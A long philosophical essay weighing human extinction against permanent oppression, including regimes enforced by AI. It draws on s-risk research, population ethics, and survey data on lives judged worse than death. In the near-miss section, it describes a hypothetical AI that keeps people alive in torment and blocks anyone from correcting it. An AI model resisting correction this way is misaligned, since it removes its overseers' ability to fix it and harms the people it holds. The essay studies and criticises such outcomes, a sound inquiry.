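In 1958 Irving Kristol, the American co-editor of the magazine *Encounter*, asked whether having no world at all could ever be preferable to some worlds. *The Quick and the Dead*, an editorial in *Worldview* that May, answered that it never could. That may be correct about Soviet rule, but it is much too strong as a general claim, because in a world where everyone lives at grade 5, survival benefits none of the survivors.

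The reader who faulted Bostrom for leaving out inescapable servitude thought AI could bring about something like it. The reader considered this much worse than everyone's death, and typical of many cases where alignment nearly succeeds, including the case where powerful people align the AI to themselves. Someone had once suggested to the reader that, because humans are at least slightly altruistic, some of the powerful would set up "nature preserves" where everyone else could live happily. The reader replied that humans have other urges too, and asked why most of the powerless wouldn't end up with a nastier owner.

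Another reader thought Bostrom had left such outcomes out on purpose, as too exotic for a paper about ordinary trade-offs between lives, but pointed out that a milder version isn't exotic. Governments and AI companies already worry that their ideological enemies might win forever, as Hook did about a different rival, and they usually have China and the United States in mind.

In 2022, a LessWrong writer went further and argued against aligning AI at all. The writer agreed that a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone. But an AI that turned the world into paperclips, the stock example of misalignment, would only kill people who were going to die within a century anyway, while an aligned AI could keep them alive and do whatever its controllers wished to them. Death has always limited how long a victim can be tortured. An AI that could run human minds on computers would remove that limit,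 and it could also create enormous numbers of new victims and stop them from ever getting used to the pain. The writer thought that almost everyone has some group they would like to see suffer, and that nothing would stop the suffering once a controller's values were locked in. The writer therefore considered the paperclip AI the least horrible of the plausible futures.

Several people replied that the writer had exaggerated human cruelty. One thought that only a very small share of ordinary people had ever become sadists, and that extreme torture is rare. The reply was that sadists don't need to be common, since slave owners who abused their slaves were taking advantage of a society that mostly didn't care. Another person denied that extreme suffering is worse than extinction.

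Part of the post's argument doesn't depend on whether rulers would be cruel, which is an empirical question. An uncontrolled AI that doesn't care about people leads to roughly one outcome for them, death. If somebody controls the AI, people's lives can be anything from very good to torment, so successful alignment makes possible outcomes both better and worse than death.

Researchers call the worst of these outcomes s-risks. Max Daniel, who then worked at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), defined them in a 2017 talk as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. He placed them beyond extinction on Bostrom's chart, which sorts risks by how many they affect and how badly. He stressed that nobody has to intend them. A civilisation might cause suffering in digital minds as a side effect of getting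 something it wanted, much as farmers keep animals in cages without hating them. A regime that torments a few thousand heretics is just as bad for each of them, but its scale is too small to make it an s-risk by this definition.

### Why a near miss could be worse than a clear failure

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has argued that an AI that is almost aligned could be worse than one that is nowhere near. The argument has four steps:

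1. An AI that is indifferent to people has no use for them. It needs their land, energy and atoms for something else, or wants them out of the way, so it kills them. Their suffering ends there.
2. An AI that keeps people alive for centuries probably has aims that refer to people. Developers are likely to produce such aims only by partly succeeding.
3. Aims can refer to people and still leave out something vital. An AI that aims to prevent deaths might keep people alive in constant pain. One reader of the 2022 post imagined an AI stretching a person's face into a smile for eternity.
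4. The AI then protects the bad state. If a person dies or escapes, or if someone tries to correct the AI, its aim is less well satisfied, so it prevents all of these.

If the argument is right, then as developers get closer to their target, the outcome may change from death to something worse before it becomes a good life.

A small accident at OpenAI shows how a system trained on human preferences can end up pursuing the opposite of them. In 2019, researchers there reported that a programming error had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. The model wrote fluent but sexually explicit text, which the raters had been told to mark lowest. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A model with no connection to human ratings couldn't have gone wrong in this way. Nobody was hurt, and the researchers could fix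 the bug.

An AI that keeps people alive in misery by mistake is misaligned, but it isn't the AI that causes extinction in the main comparison. In the oppressive version of this case, an aligned AI does exactly what its controllers intend, but the controllers' concern for other people has gaps. The first two steps also apply here, as does the fourth, because the AI protects whatever state its controllers want.

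The near-miss argument doesn't show that trying to align AI is a mistake, because the same work also makes success more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chances without further work are 90% death, 1% a near miss and 9% success, and that further work changes them to 50%, 10% and 40%. The work then adds 31 percentage points of success and 9 of near misses, so it is worth doing unless a near miss is more than about 3.4 times as bad as success is good. Torment could easily be that bad. But nobody knows the probabilities, and the third step is open to doubt. An AI whose aims refer to people closely enough to keep them alive may well have picked up some aversion to their pain too, since people talk about pain a great deal.

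### How much weight to give suffering

Everyone who thinks welfare matters counts suffering against a regime. People with *suffering-focused* views give suffering special priority, though they differ on how much.

In negative utilitarianism, the strictest version of this view, only suffering counts. An empty world scores zero, the best possible score, and any world with suffering scores lower. A negative utilitarian therefore ranks a quick and painless extinction above all five grades of oppression, unless the regime abolishes suffering completely. She also ranks it above a free and flourishing society in which one person occasionally has a headache. Oppression matters to her only through the suffering it causes, so if a regime rewired its subjects never to suffer, she would prefer it to a free society with any suffering.

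In a short 1958 paper, the philosopher R. N. Smart used this consequence as an objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race, and pointed out that negative utilitarians would have to tell him to use it. Most people take this as a reason to reject the theory.

Weaker views give happiness some weight but give suffering more. One can write the value of a world as H − kS, where H is total happiness, S is total suffering and k is at least 1. In the earlier regime, where nine tenths of people live at a quality of 1 and the rest at −4, the average value per person is 0.9 − 0.4k. The regime is better than extinction when k is 1, which gives an average of 0.5, but worse when k is above 2.25.

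Some people think that no amount of ordinary happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain intensity. This threshold view differs most from the weighted view when there are few victims. Suppose that ten billion people live contentedly at 1 while the regime holds 5,000 heretics in torment at −1,000. On the weighted view, extinction would be better only if k exceeded 2,000. On the threshold view, extinction would be better even if there were only one heretic, and that person would probably not find the conclusion absurd, even if others did.

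On an impersonal view, what an AI does after killing everyone also matters. Tomasik argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that even pure negative utilitarians might want to prevent disasters such as nuclear war, because most would leave survivors. He expected those survivors to be more hostile to one another and more likely to race carelessly towards AI. In 2015 he added that he had become less hopeful about this, because some disasters, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, might kill everyone. He no longer supported work to reduce extinction risks that don't come from AI.

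He thought extinction by AI was very different, because most such AIs would colonise space and spread suffering through the galaxy, much as most human civilisations would. If so, the comparison is wrong to count extinction by misaligned AI as zero. The 2022 post had considered a version of this worry, that an AI might contain small processes capable of suffering because they are useful for its work. Its reply was that an aligned AI would then contain them too, since most people don't even care about animals. None of this affects a purely personal assessment, where all that matters to the woman is that she would be dead.

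### Which regimes the two grounds rule out

The table shows how the two grounds apply to a permanent regime of each grade. None of these people used the scale, so the placements are an interpretation of the arguments above.

| Grade | Worse than extinction because of lost freedom? | Worse than extinction because of suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A ban on some pleasures | Only if domination alone is enough | No |
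| 2. Strict law over speech, religion, work and family | Only if every other good depends on freedom | Rarely |
| 3. Total surveillance with punishment of dissent | Yes, for someone who agrees with Jaspers | Depends on how many people are punished, and how badly |
| 4. Inescapable servitude | Yes, on most versions | Yes if the servants are miserable, no if they are content |
| 5. Deliberate torment | Yes | Yes, if it is widespread or extreme suffering has priority |

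The two columns differ most on grade 4 with contented servants. Soviet rule at its worst was grade 3, with labour camps at grade 4 or 5, and it lacked the abundance. Russell imagined a sky full of satellites carrying hydrogen bombs, and thought that constant terror alone might eventually make people prefer sudden disaster. Surveillance at grade 3 could have a similar effect, even on someone who never breaks a rule.

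Anyone who defends the woman for accepting the offer can fairly say that most restriction isn't torment. A ban on gambling or compulsory worship has little in common with what the 2022 post described, and it would be a mistake to reject a grade 2 regime because grade 5 is horrifying. People who focus on suffering mostly have to concede this, but they can reply that a person accepting the offer doesn't know that she will stay at grade 2. If she expects a quality of 0.1 with 99% probability and −10 with 1%, the average is slightly below zero, at −0.001. A small chance of torment can therefore outweigh a modest life, but for a good life, with a quality of 0.8, the chance would have to be above about 7%.

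### Killing people who want to live

Both grounds seem to permit something monstrous, because if a regime is worse than extinction, killing everyone would apparently be a kindness, even to the many people who want to go on living. One reader of the 2022 post asked whether its conclusion amounted to supporting the genocide of all humanity, and suggested arguing against building advanced AI at all.

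Judging one outcome to be better than another doesn't give anyone permission to bring it about. A doctor may believe that a patient would be better off dead and still have no right to kill him. People who accept a right not to be killed can say that extinction would be less bad than grade 5 for everyone, and also that nobody may cause it. A strict negative utilitarian can't easily say this, because her theory doesn't include rights. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who works on suffering-focused ethics, has pointed out that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem, because under their theory it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if someone could do so.

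In practice, people with suffering-focused views tend to recommend gentler measures. Tomasik thought it more useful to promote compromise between groups with different values, and to build the political institutions that make it possible before anyone develops very capable AI. He expected a cautious, cooperative project to cause much less suffering than a race. People who want humanity to survive can also accept this advice.

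The 2022 post is harder to excuse. Its writer didn't propose killing anyone, but promised to oppose any measure that made AI more likely to share human values, while expecting unaligned AI to kill everyone. Blocking measures that could prevent those deaths would make the writer partly responsible for them. The position is defensible only if grade 5 or something like it is by far the most likely result of successful alignment, and the writer gives little evidence for that beyond examples of past cruelty.

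### Deciding for everyone

A person may prefer death to life under an oppressive regime but have no right to choose death for other people. *Worldview* made this the centre of its reply to Kristol, arguing that a man may choose death for himself only for the sake of life for others, and that he cannot take part in the suicide of the human race. Russell applied the point to neutral countries. He could see no justice in Americans inflicting death on innumerable people in India and Africa who wished only to be let alone, whatever right Americans had to defend their own form of government.

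Hook's side can reply, in part, that surrender also decides for other people. Those who accept a permanent regime accept it on behalf of children who will never know anything else and minorities whom it will treat worse than those who accepted it. But choosing extinction is more final for each person, because a survivor can still judge the regime for herself and, if she has a way out, act on her judgement.

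The freedom ground is therefore much weaker when a regime allows exit, meaning that it lets people leave by dying. Hook could refuse to live under such a regime and Russell could carry on, without either imposing his choice on the other. Extinction would take everything from Russell and give Hook nothing he couldn't have anyway. This is a strong reason to think a regime with exit is better than extinction, even for people who hate it, provided they know what is happening to them and the choice is really theirs. The reason is weaker for children and for people whose minds the controllers have altered.

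At grades 4 and 5 people have no way out, so individual choices can't settle the matter. Either outcome overrides someone's preference, because survival forces the people in torment to endure it and extinction takes the lives of people who would have been content. Such a regime also wouldn't give anyone what Russell's neutrals wanted, which was to be left alone.

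## The view that permanent oppression is nearly as great a loss as extinction

Someone who judges outcomes impersonally can think that survival under an oppressive regime is better than extinction and still consider it nearly as great a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the best future humanity could reach is worth 100, a comfortable but permanently narrow one is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0. The narrow future then loses 99 points of value, compared with 100 for extinction.

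On this view, preventing permanent oppression is almost as important as preventing extinction. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the best future adds 1 to the expected value of the future, and moving a point from the regime to the best future adds 0.99. Moving a point from extinction to the regime adds only 0.01, so someone who reasons this way has very little reason to work for survival under the regime.

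The regime is still better than extinction, and the one remaining unit may not be small. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on existential risk, cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth and another estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated people if it spreads through the universe. The first number is practically zero as a fraction of the second, but it is still ten thousand trillion lives.

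The woman living under the regime loses little of the missing 99, because nearly all of it consists of good lives that other people would have had. Suppose a long free life is worth 100 to her and a long life under the code is worth 60. By the earlier rule, p < 1 − R/F, she should accept an extinction risk of up to 40% to escape the regime. The impersonal assessor should accept a risk of up to 99%, and so would risk her life at odds she would never accept, mostly for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

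### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept the substance of his earlier definition and specified that the potential at stake is for *desirable* development. He replaced his bangs, crunches and shrieks with classes based on technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. The regime of the woman's controllers could fall into either of two classes without being cruel. If they stop research before maturity, it belongs with permanent stagnation. If they reach maturity and keep the code, it belongs with futures that realise maturity in an irredeemably flawed way.

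In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He lists extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia, some people want an *enforced* one, and most people want a *desired* one. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example of the enforced kind. The woman's regime is also enforced if only the controllers and a devout minority favour it. If the AI then altered everyone else's mind, it would become a desired dystopia without any change in the law, and Ord would still count it as a catastrophe. It is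 less clear whether a comfortable life under a strict code has "little" value in his sense, because it may have plenty of value in itself but very little compared with what humanity could have had.

Another philosopher, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds a problem with the word "potential". If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as before, yet the takeover seems plainly to be an existential catastrophe. She therefore prefers to look at expected value. An event counts if

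(V − V₁) / (V − V₀) > α,

where V is the expected value of the future before the event, V₁ is its expected value given the event, and V₀ is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The threshold α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 50 before the takeover, on the scale where the best future is 100 and extinction is 0. A regime worth 1, with a 1% chance of giving way to the best future, lowers this to about 2. That is 96% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover meets both thresholds. A permanent regime worth 10 loses 80% of the expected value and meets only the lower threshold. A permanent regime worth 30 loses 40% and meets neither.

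The answer also depends on how good the prospects were beforehand. If extinction was 99.9% certain and the only alternative was the best future, the expected value was 0.1, and a regime worth 1 is a tenfold improvement. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that raises expected value by about as much as the future was already worth, or more. The same regime could therefore be an existential catastrophe if prospects were good beforehand, but an existential eucatastrophe if extinction was almost certain. The woman's case is of the second kind, because her only alternative is extinction.

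A regime's subjects may not know how bad their prospects are. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably expects, given the evidence, that the resistance will win. Russell's argument that tyrannies end would seem sound to them, but it would be wrong. Greaves wants to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later discover the truth are only learning about it. The discovery is terrible news, but it doesn't make the regime any more permanent. So she asks what difference an event would make to the future, rather than what people should expect once they hear of it.

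### How much a comfortable regime loses

A category for anything about as bad as extinction or worse groups a dull but pleasant regime with one that torments everybody. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a finer scale in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). The top grade, strong utopia, achieves at least 95% of the value the future could have had. The next grades down are weak utopia, "pretty good" and two kinds of "meh", one with a lot of conscious experience and one with little or none. Weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and strong dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

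Soares counts a future as "pretty good" only if it is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person today. A contented population that never leaves Earth would therefore probably rank as "meh", whether or not anybody oppressed it. An AI that killed everyone and filled space with unconscious machinery would also rank as "meh", but one grade below the contented population. Unlike the 100-to-0 scale above, this scale separates both outcomes from dystopia.

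According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, many people who expect superintelligent AI treat the outcomes as "effectively all-or-nothing", depending on alignment. *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues published there in 2025, argues against concentrating on survival alone. In their view, humanity could survive, become rich and free, and still miss most of the value available to it through a single lasting moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly.

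Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity has a 75% chance of surviving, and that if it survives, its future will be worth 20 on average, where 100 is the best possible. Removing the risk of extinction would add 5 to the expected value (25% of 20). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 60 (75% of 80), or twelve times as much. If the 20 is about right, this is a strong reason to care about more than survival. But much of the shortfall wouldn't look like oppression to the people living in it, who might be very happy.

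The argument so far also assumes that an oppressive regime would be worth close to nothing, which nobody has shown. A devout regime might want as many worshippers as possible and settle the galaxy with them. If they were numerous and fairly happy, the regime might be worth 60 out of 100 rather than 1, and its permanence would be a much smaller loss than extinction.

### Adding up lives

That last judgement relies on the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. If 10 billion people are born because of a regime, each with a lifetime welfare of +5, the regime adds 50 billion. The total view is the simplest explanation of why extinction would be such an enormous loss, but it also implies that a large oppressed population can be better than a smaller free one. Ten billion free people at +100 total 1,000 billion, while 300 billion subjects at +5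 total 1,500 billion. This is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger one with lives barely worth living would be better.

Broome measures lifetime welfare from a critical level, partly to avoid this. If the level is 10, each person at +5 counts as −5, so the 10 billion subjects make the world worse by 50 billion, and extinction would be better. With 300 billion subjects the loss would be 1,500 billion, so the population growth that counts in the regime's favor on the total view counts heavily against it here.

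People in the woman's position are less likely to fall below the critical level than the example suggests. The level applies to a whole life, and Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this favours long lives, so one life with a total welfare of 10 is better than two proportionally shorter lives with 5 each. A subject with a quality of life of only 0.1 a year would accumulate 140 over Bostrom's 1,400 years, twice what someone gets from seventy years at a quality of 1. If the critical level is low enough that most ordinary lives today exceed it, hers would too.

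### If new happy lives count for nothing

Many people don't think the absence of future people is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born aren't harmed by missing out. Most people drawn to this view still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. Together, these beliefs lead to the *procreation asymmetry*, on which adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

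If the asymmetry is right, the numbers at the start of this section can't be used, because most of the 100 came from creating happy people. The people alive now would still lose everything in an extinction, but they would lose only some of it under a comfortable regime, so the regime would be a much smaller loss for them.

But the asymmetry seems to create a new case for extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagined the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have descendants. Among billions of descendants, some would surely be miserable. If their misery counts and the happiness of the rest doesn't, it would be better to have none. The table applies this reasoning to two regimes and covers only the people born under them.

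| What counts | 10 billion people at +5 | 9 billion at +20 and 1 billion at −50 |
|---|---|---|
| All welfare | +50 billion | +130 billion |
| Welfare relative to a critical level of 10 | −50 billion | +30 billion |
| Only lives not worth living | 0 | −50 billion |

Each regime is better than extinction on some views and not on others. On the view in the bottom row, almost any free society would also be no better than extinction, since some of its members would have terrible lives too.

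Mogensen thinks that the argument behind the bottom row fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. In his example, Afryea is alone, with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok and Csaba at 1 each doesn't make things worse, since both have lives worth living. If Beom-seok's welfare then falls by 2 to −1 and Csaba's rises by 4 to 5, that is plausibly an improvement overall. So the final world isn't worse than the one with Afryea alone, even though it contains a life not worth living. A regime with a miserable minority need not be worse than extinction either, if enough of its other subjects do well.

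This defence of survival has a problem, because neutral lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose that Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. This is no better than Afryea existing alone at 5, even though she gains and his life seems a neutral addition. It would be better if both had 5, because the total would be higher and they would be equal. But even that is no better than Afryea alone at 5, since it only adds a life worth living. In the same way, someone who accepts the asymmetry may be unable to say that survival under the regime is better for the world than extinction, even if everyone alive today gains from it and every later life is worth living. The woman would still have her personal reason to accept the offer.

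### Achievement and preservation

Welfare may not be the only thing that matters about the future. Perfectionists value excellence in art, science and other pursuits for its own sake. If we judge a history by its total excellence, even a regime under which people achieved little would add some value. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average excellence, as people tend to do when they judge careers. He thinks Francis Ford Coppola's achievement as a film-maker would arguably have been greater had he retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same applies to a species, ten thousand years of mediocre, officially approved art could make human history worse than if it had ended early, even if no one suffered. This would be awkward for Russell, who rested his plea for humanity on what it might still achieve.

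The philosopher Johann Frick has also made a conservative case for survival. He argues that humanity is valuable for its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that people who recognise the value of a thing want it to continue. On this view, extinction is clearly worse than a regime that leaves those capacities intact, regardless of how many possible future people are never created in either case. The view gives much less reason to prefer extinction's alternative if that is a regime that dulls everyone's judgement to keep the peace. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection, given its record of cruelty and the number of other species it has destroyed.

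### Whose values these are

Cremer and Kemp object that the usual framework for existential risk depends on values most people don't share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to total utilitarianism, to transhumanism (the belief that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living) and to strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should decide some choices. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and a 2007 survey in which 90% of the World Transhumanist Association members who responded were men. Neither survey measures what the general public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry that a small group with rich backers would decide which risks everyone else should run.

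Their most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technical progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, this is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Two outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad, but it is hardly less strange to score the loss at 99 for this future and 100 for the war, since most people would surely say that the billion years had gone well.

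Cremer and Kemp also criticise the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then reflects at length on what its potential is. They argue that people can't guard against dystopia until they have decided what would count as one, which already requires a judgement about what is valuable.

Greaves's paper contains much of a reply to Cremer and Kemp. She points out that a person can think extinction enormously bad without being a total utilitarian. Even people who doubt that it is so bad, she adds, would probably regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, though they would need to measure it against something other than extinction. Cremer and Kemp also allow that there may be futures almost nobody would want to live in. Their objection is therefore weak against calling grade 4 or 5 a catastrophe, but strong against treating comfortable life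 at grade 1 or 2 as nearly equivalent to extinction, because that judgment depends on how much one values vast numbers of future people or posthuman abilities.

They would like researchers to pay more attention to the public's moral intuitions, through surveys and organised deliberation. Surveys alone may not help much. In Parfit's case Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, but truthfully promise that any children the victims have will suffer slightly less than they do. If the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, the victims should have children. Most population ethicists find this conclusion absurd. Yet when Mogensen and several colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to favour adding miserable people if that raised the average. When asked about this in the abstract, they rated it mildly bad,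 with a mean of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral.

Cremer and Kemp also fear that people trying to prevent extinction will build tools of oppression. They point to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous technology, which an authoritarian state could take over. Suppose that such a system would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 6, leaving the best future 1 point less likely. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction would build it. If extinction is worth 0, the tyranny 1 and the best future 100, the impersonal assessor should refuse, since the system lowers expected value by 0.94. The woman values life under the code at 60, so for her the system raises expected value by 2.6, and she has reason to support it.

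## How harsh a life must be before people judge it not worth living

The woman's value of 60 for life under the code was invented. Replacing it with a real figure would require knowing what sort of life people judge to be no better than death. Nobody has lived for centuries under an AI that enforces a moral code, so the nearest evidence comes from people who are gravely ill, paralysed, in prison or under a dictatorship. Each group differs from her in ways that affect how well its answers apply to her.

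### Trading years for health

Health economists have long put numbers on states worse than death, because health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. In Britain they mostly use the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a state of ill health and asks someone to imagine ten years in it, followed by death. The interviewer then asks how many years in full health, also followed by death, would be just as good. Someone who answers seven gives the state a value of 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

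That question can't produce a negative number, since nobody can answer with fewer than zero years. So if the person would rather die at once than spend any time in the state, the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of it. The choice is now between ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and x healthy years followed by death. If the two seem equally good, the state's value is

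(x − 10)/10.

Someone who would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones rates the state at −0.6. Someone who would give up all ten healthy years rates it at −1, the lowest possible score.

The newest British figures come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults representative of the UK population. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels of severity for each. Each person valued ten combinations of these levels, and a statistical model estimated the rest. The worst state, with all five problems at their most severe, was valued at −0.567, which is equivalent to giving up about 5.7 of the ten healthy years to avoid it. In the earlier British set, from interviews in the 1990s,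 its value was −0.594. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

So a representative sample of the public thinks some lives are worse than none, contrary to the *Worldview* editorial that answered Kristol. But how bad a life must be to count as worse than none varies considerably. An earlier set of values for England, which the same body declined to adopt because of doubts about the data, put the worst state at only −0.285. The 1990s set gave negative values to about a third of the states it covered, more than any other country's set. Another common health questionnaire has no states worse than death.

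People's answers also depend on how researchers describe a person's circumstances. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment in which people in three countries chose between different states of health. With no further details, the British answers implied that 12.2% of the states were worse than being dead. When the description added that the person had three months to live and little support, the share rose to 24.6%. It rose from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia.

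These numbers are only indirectly useful for judging life under a regime that has cured disease. Its subjects can walk and wash, and few are in pain. Oppression could lower their scores on the anxiety or depression dimension, and perhaps on usual activities, but the questionnaire treats both dimensions as matters of health. A healthy writer silenced by a censor would get a perfect score unless the ban made her anxious or depressed. The British public now gives those two dimensions more weight than it did in the 1990s, which is some reason to think that living in constant fear at grade 3 would make a person's life much worse. None of the values measures what people would give up to avoid censorship or compulsory worship.

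People's reasons for preferring death may also not apply under such a regime. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *PP76 "It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced"*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana about states they considered worse than death. One reason they gave was the financial burden on themselves and their families, which abundance would remove. But a regime that punishes sin in public could still cause a lot of disgrace.

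### Predictions by the seriously ill

In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin, a lung and critical care doctor, and two colleagues asked 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital, with conditions such as advanced cancer and heart failure, to rate forms of disability on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to death or worse, 67.2% said this of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% said it of needing care round the clock. More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

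In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a health research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin advised against taking this result literally. Taken literally, it would mean that two thirds of the patients would lose nothing by dying instead of becoming incontinent. Most of the patients weren't in the conditions they were rating, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel. The question also named one problem at a time, which draws attention away from everything else in a person's life. Some patients may have pictured incontinence as part of a general decline.

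The same faults would affect a free person's statement that she would rather die than live under surveillance. Unlike the very old patients in the study Bostrom cites, she is predicting her reaction to something she hasn't experienced, and the question makes her think about cameras and informers instead of her friends or her garden. But a person can have good reason to dread something she would get used to, and Rubin thought doctors should still take patients' answers seriously because many plainly dreaded debility and loss of control.

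### Locked-in patients

People's predictions about living with a condition differ most from patients' experience in the case of locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. Patients can't move their limbs or speak, but their minds are intact, and many communicate by moving their eyes. In *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014) asked 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them clinicians, to imagine having the syndrome. 56% said they would not want to be kept alive, but 75% opposed withdrawing treatment from patients who had it.

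*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) reports 65 usable replies from 168 members of a French patients' association. The patients rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period they remembered from before the stroke. Forty-seven of them (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia, four wished for it.

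The 56% and the four out of 59 come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that outsiders are badly wrong. When Bruno and colleagues asked patients whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, 58% said no, which is close to the outsiders' figure. That included about half of those who had declared themselves happy. A patient can apparently be glad of her life and still not want doctors to make great efforts to prolong it. If so, someone who rates their present life as good might still refuse centuries more.

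A critic on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, pointed out that the survey covers under 40% of the patients approached and can't include those who are unable to communicate at all. Even if every approached patient missing from the survey was unhappy, 47 of the 168 approached, or 28%, would still be happy, which is more than most outsiders would guess. Most patients also needed a carer's help to answer. Bruno and colleagues warned that dependence on the carer might have influenced the replies, and the same concern would apply to anyone who has to answer through the people who control her life.

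Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, but Bruno and colleagues noted that unhappy patients might also die sooner, leaving a happier group behind. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013, in which nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. Comparing the same people over time removes some of this bias, but only those who survived six years could take part.

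These patients are more physically restricted than anyone would be under a strict moral code. Only 21% of them spent most of the day on activities they considered important. If most of those who replied can still rate their lives well above the midpoint, it is hard to believe that the restrictions of grade 2 alone must push a healthy person below neutral. But nobody had imposed the paralysis on these patients or was watching them for disobedience, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. At grade 3, the authorities punish dissidents by taking such relationships away.

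### Suicide in prison

In prison, other people do impose the restrictions and punish disobedience. Suicide is also an action, so studying it avoids some of the problems with hypothetical questions. For *Worldwide incidence of suicides in prison*, Mundt, Cifuentes-Gramajo and colleagues collected figures from 82 jurisdictions for 2000 to 2021. They counted 29,711 suicides in 91.2 million person-years of imprisonment, or about 33 per 100,000 prisoners a year. Most countries had rates between 24 and 89. Rates were typically two to six times as high for male prisoners as for men outside prison, and ten to thirty-two times as high for female prisoners as for women outside.

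Those ratios are alarming, but the rates are low. Even at 89 per 100,000, more than 999 in every 1,000 prisoners do not kill themselves in a given year. Distress short of suicide is much more common. The government's *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* (2026) reports 71 self-inflicted deaths in the year to June 2026, or 0.8 per 1,000 prisoners, while 152 per 1,000 harmed themselves at least once in the year to March 2026.

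Prisoners' suicide rates are also higher than other people's partly for reasons other than imprisonment. *Suicide and community justice* compares prisoners in England and Wales with offenders whom the probation service supervised in the community between 2010 and 2016. The supervised offenders had a yearly suicide rate of 118 per 100,000, compared with 83 for prisoners and 13.6 for the general population aged 30 to 49. People who enter the criminal justice system often already have addictions or mental illnesses, and prison also makes suicide physically harder.

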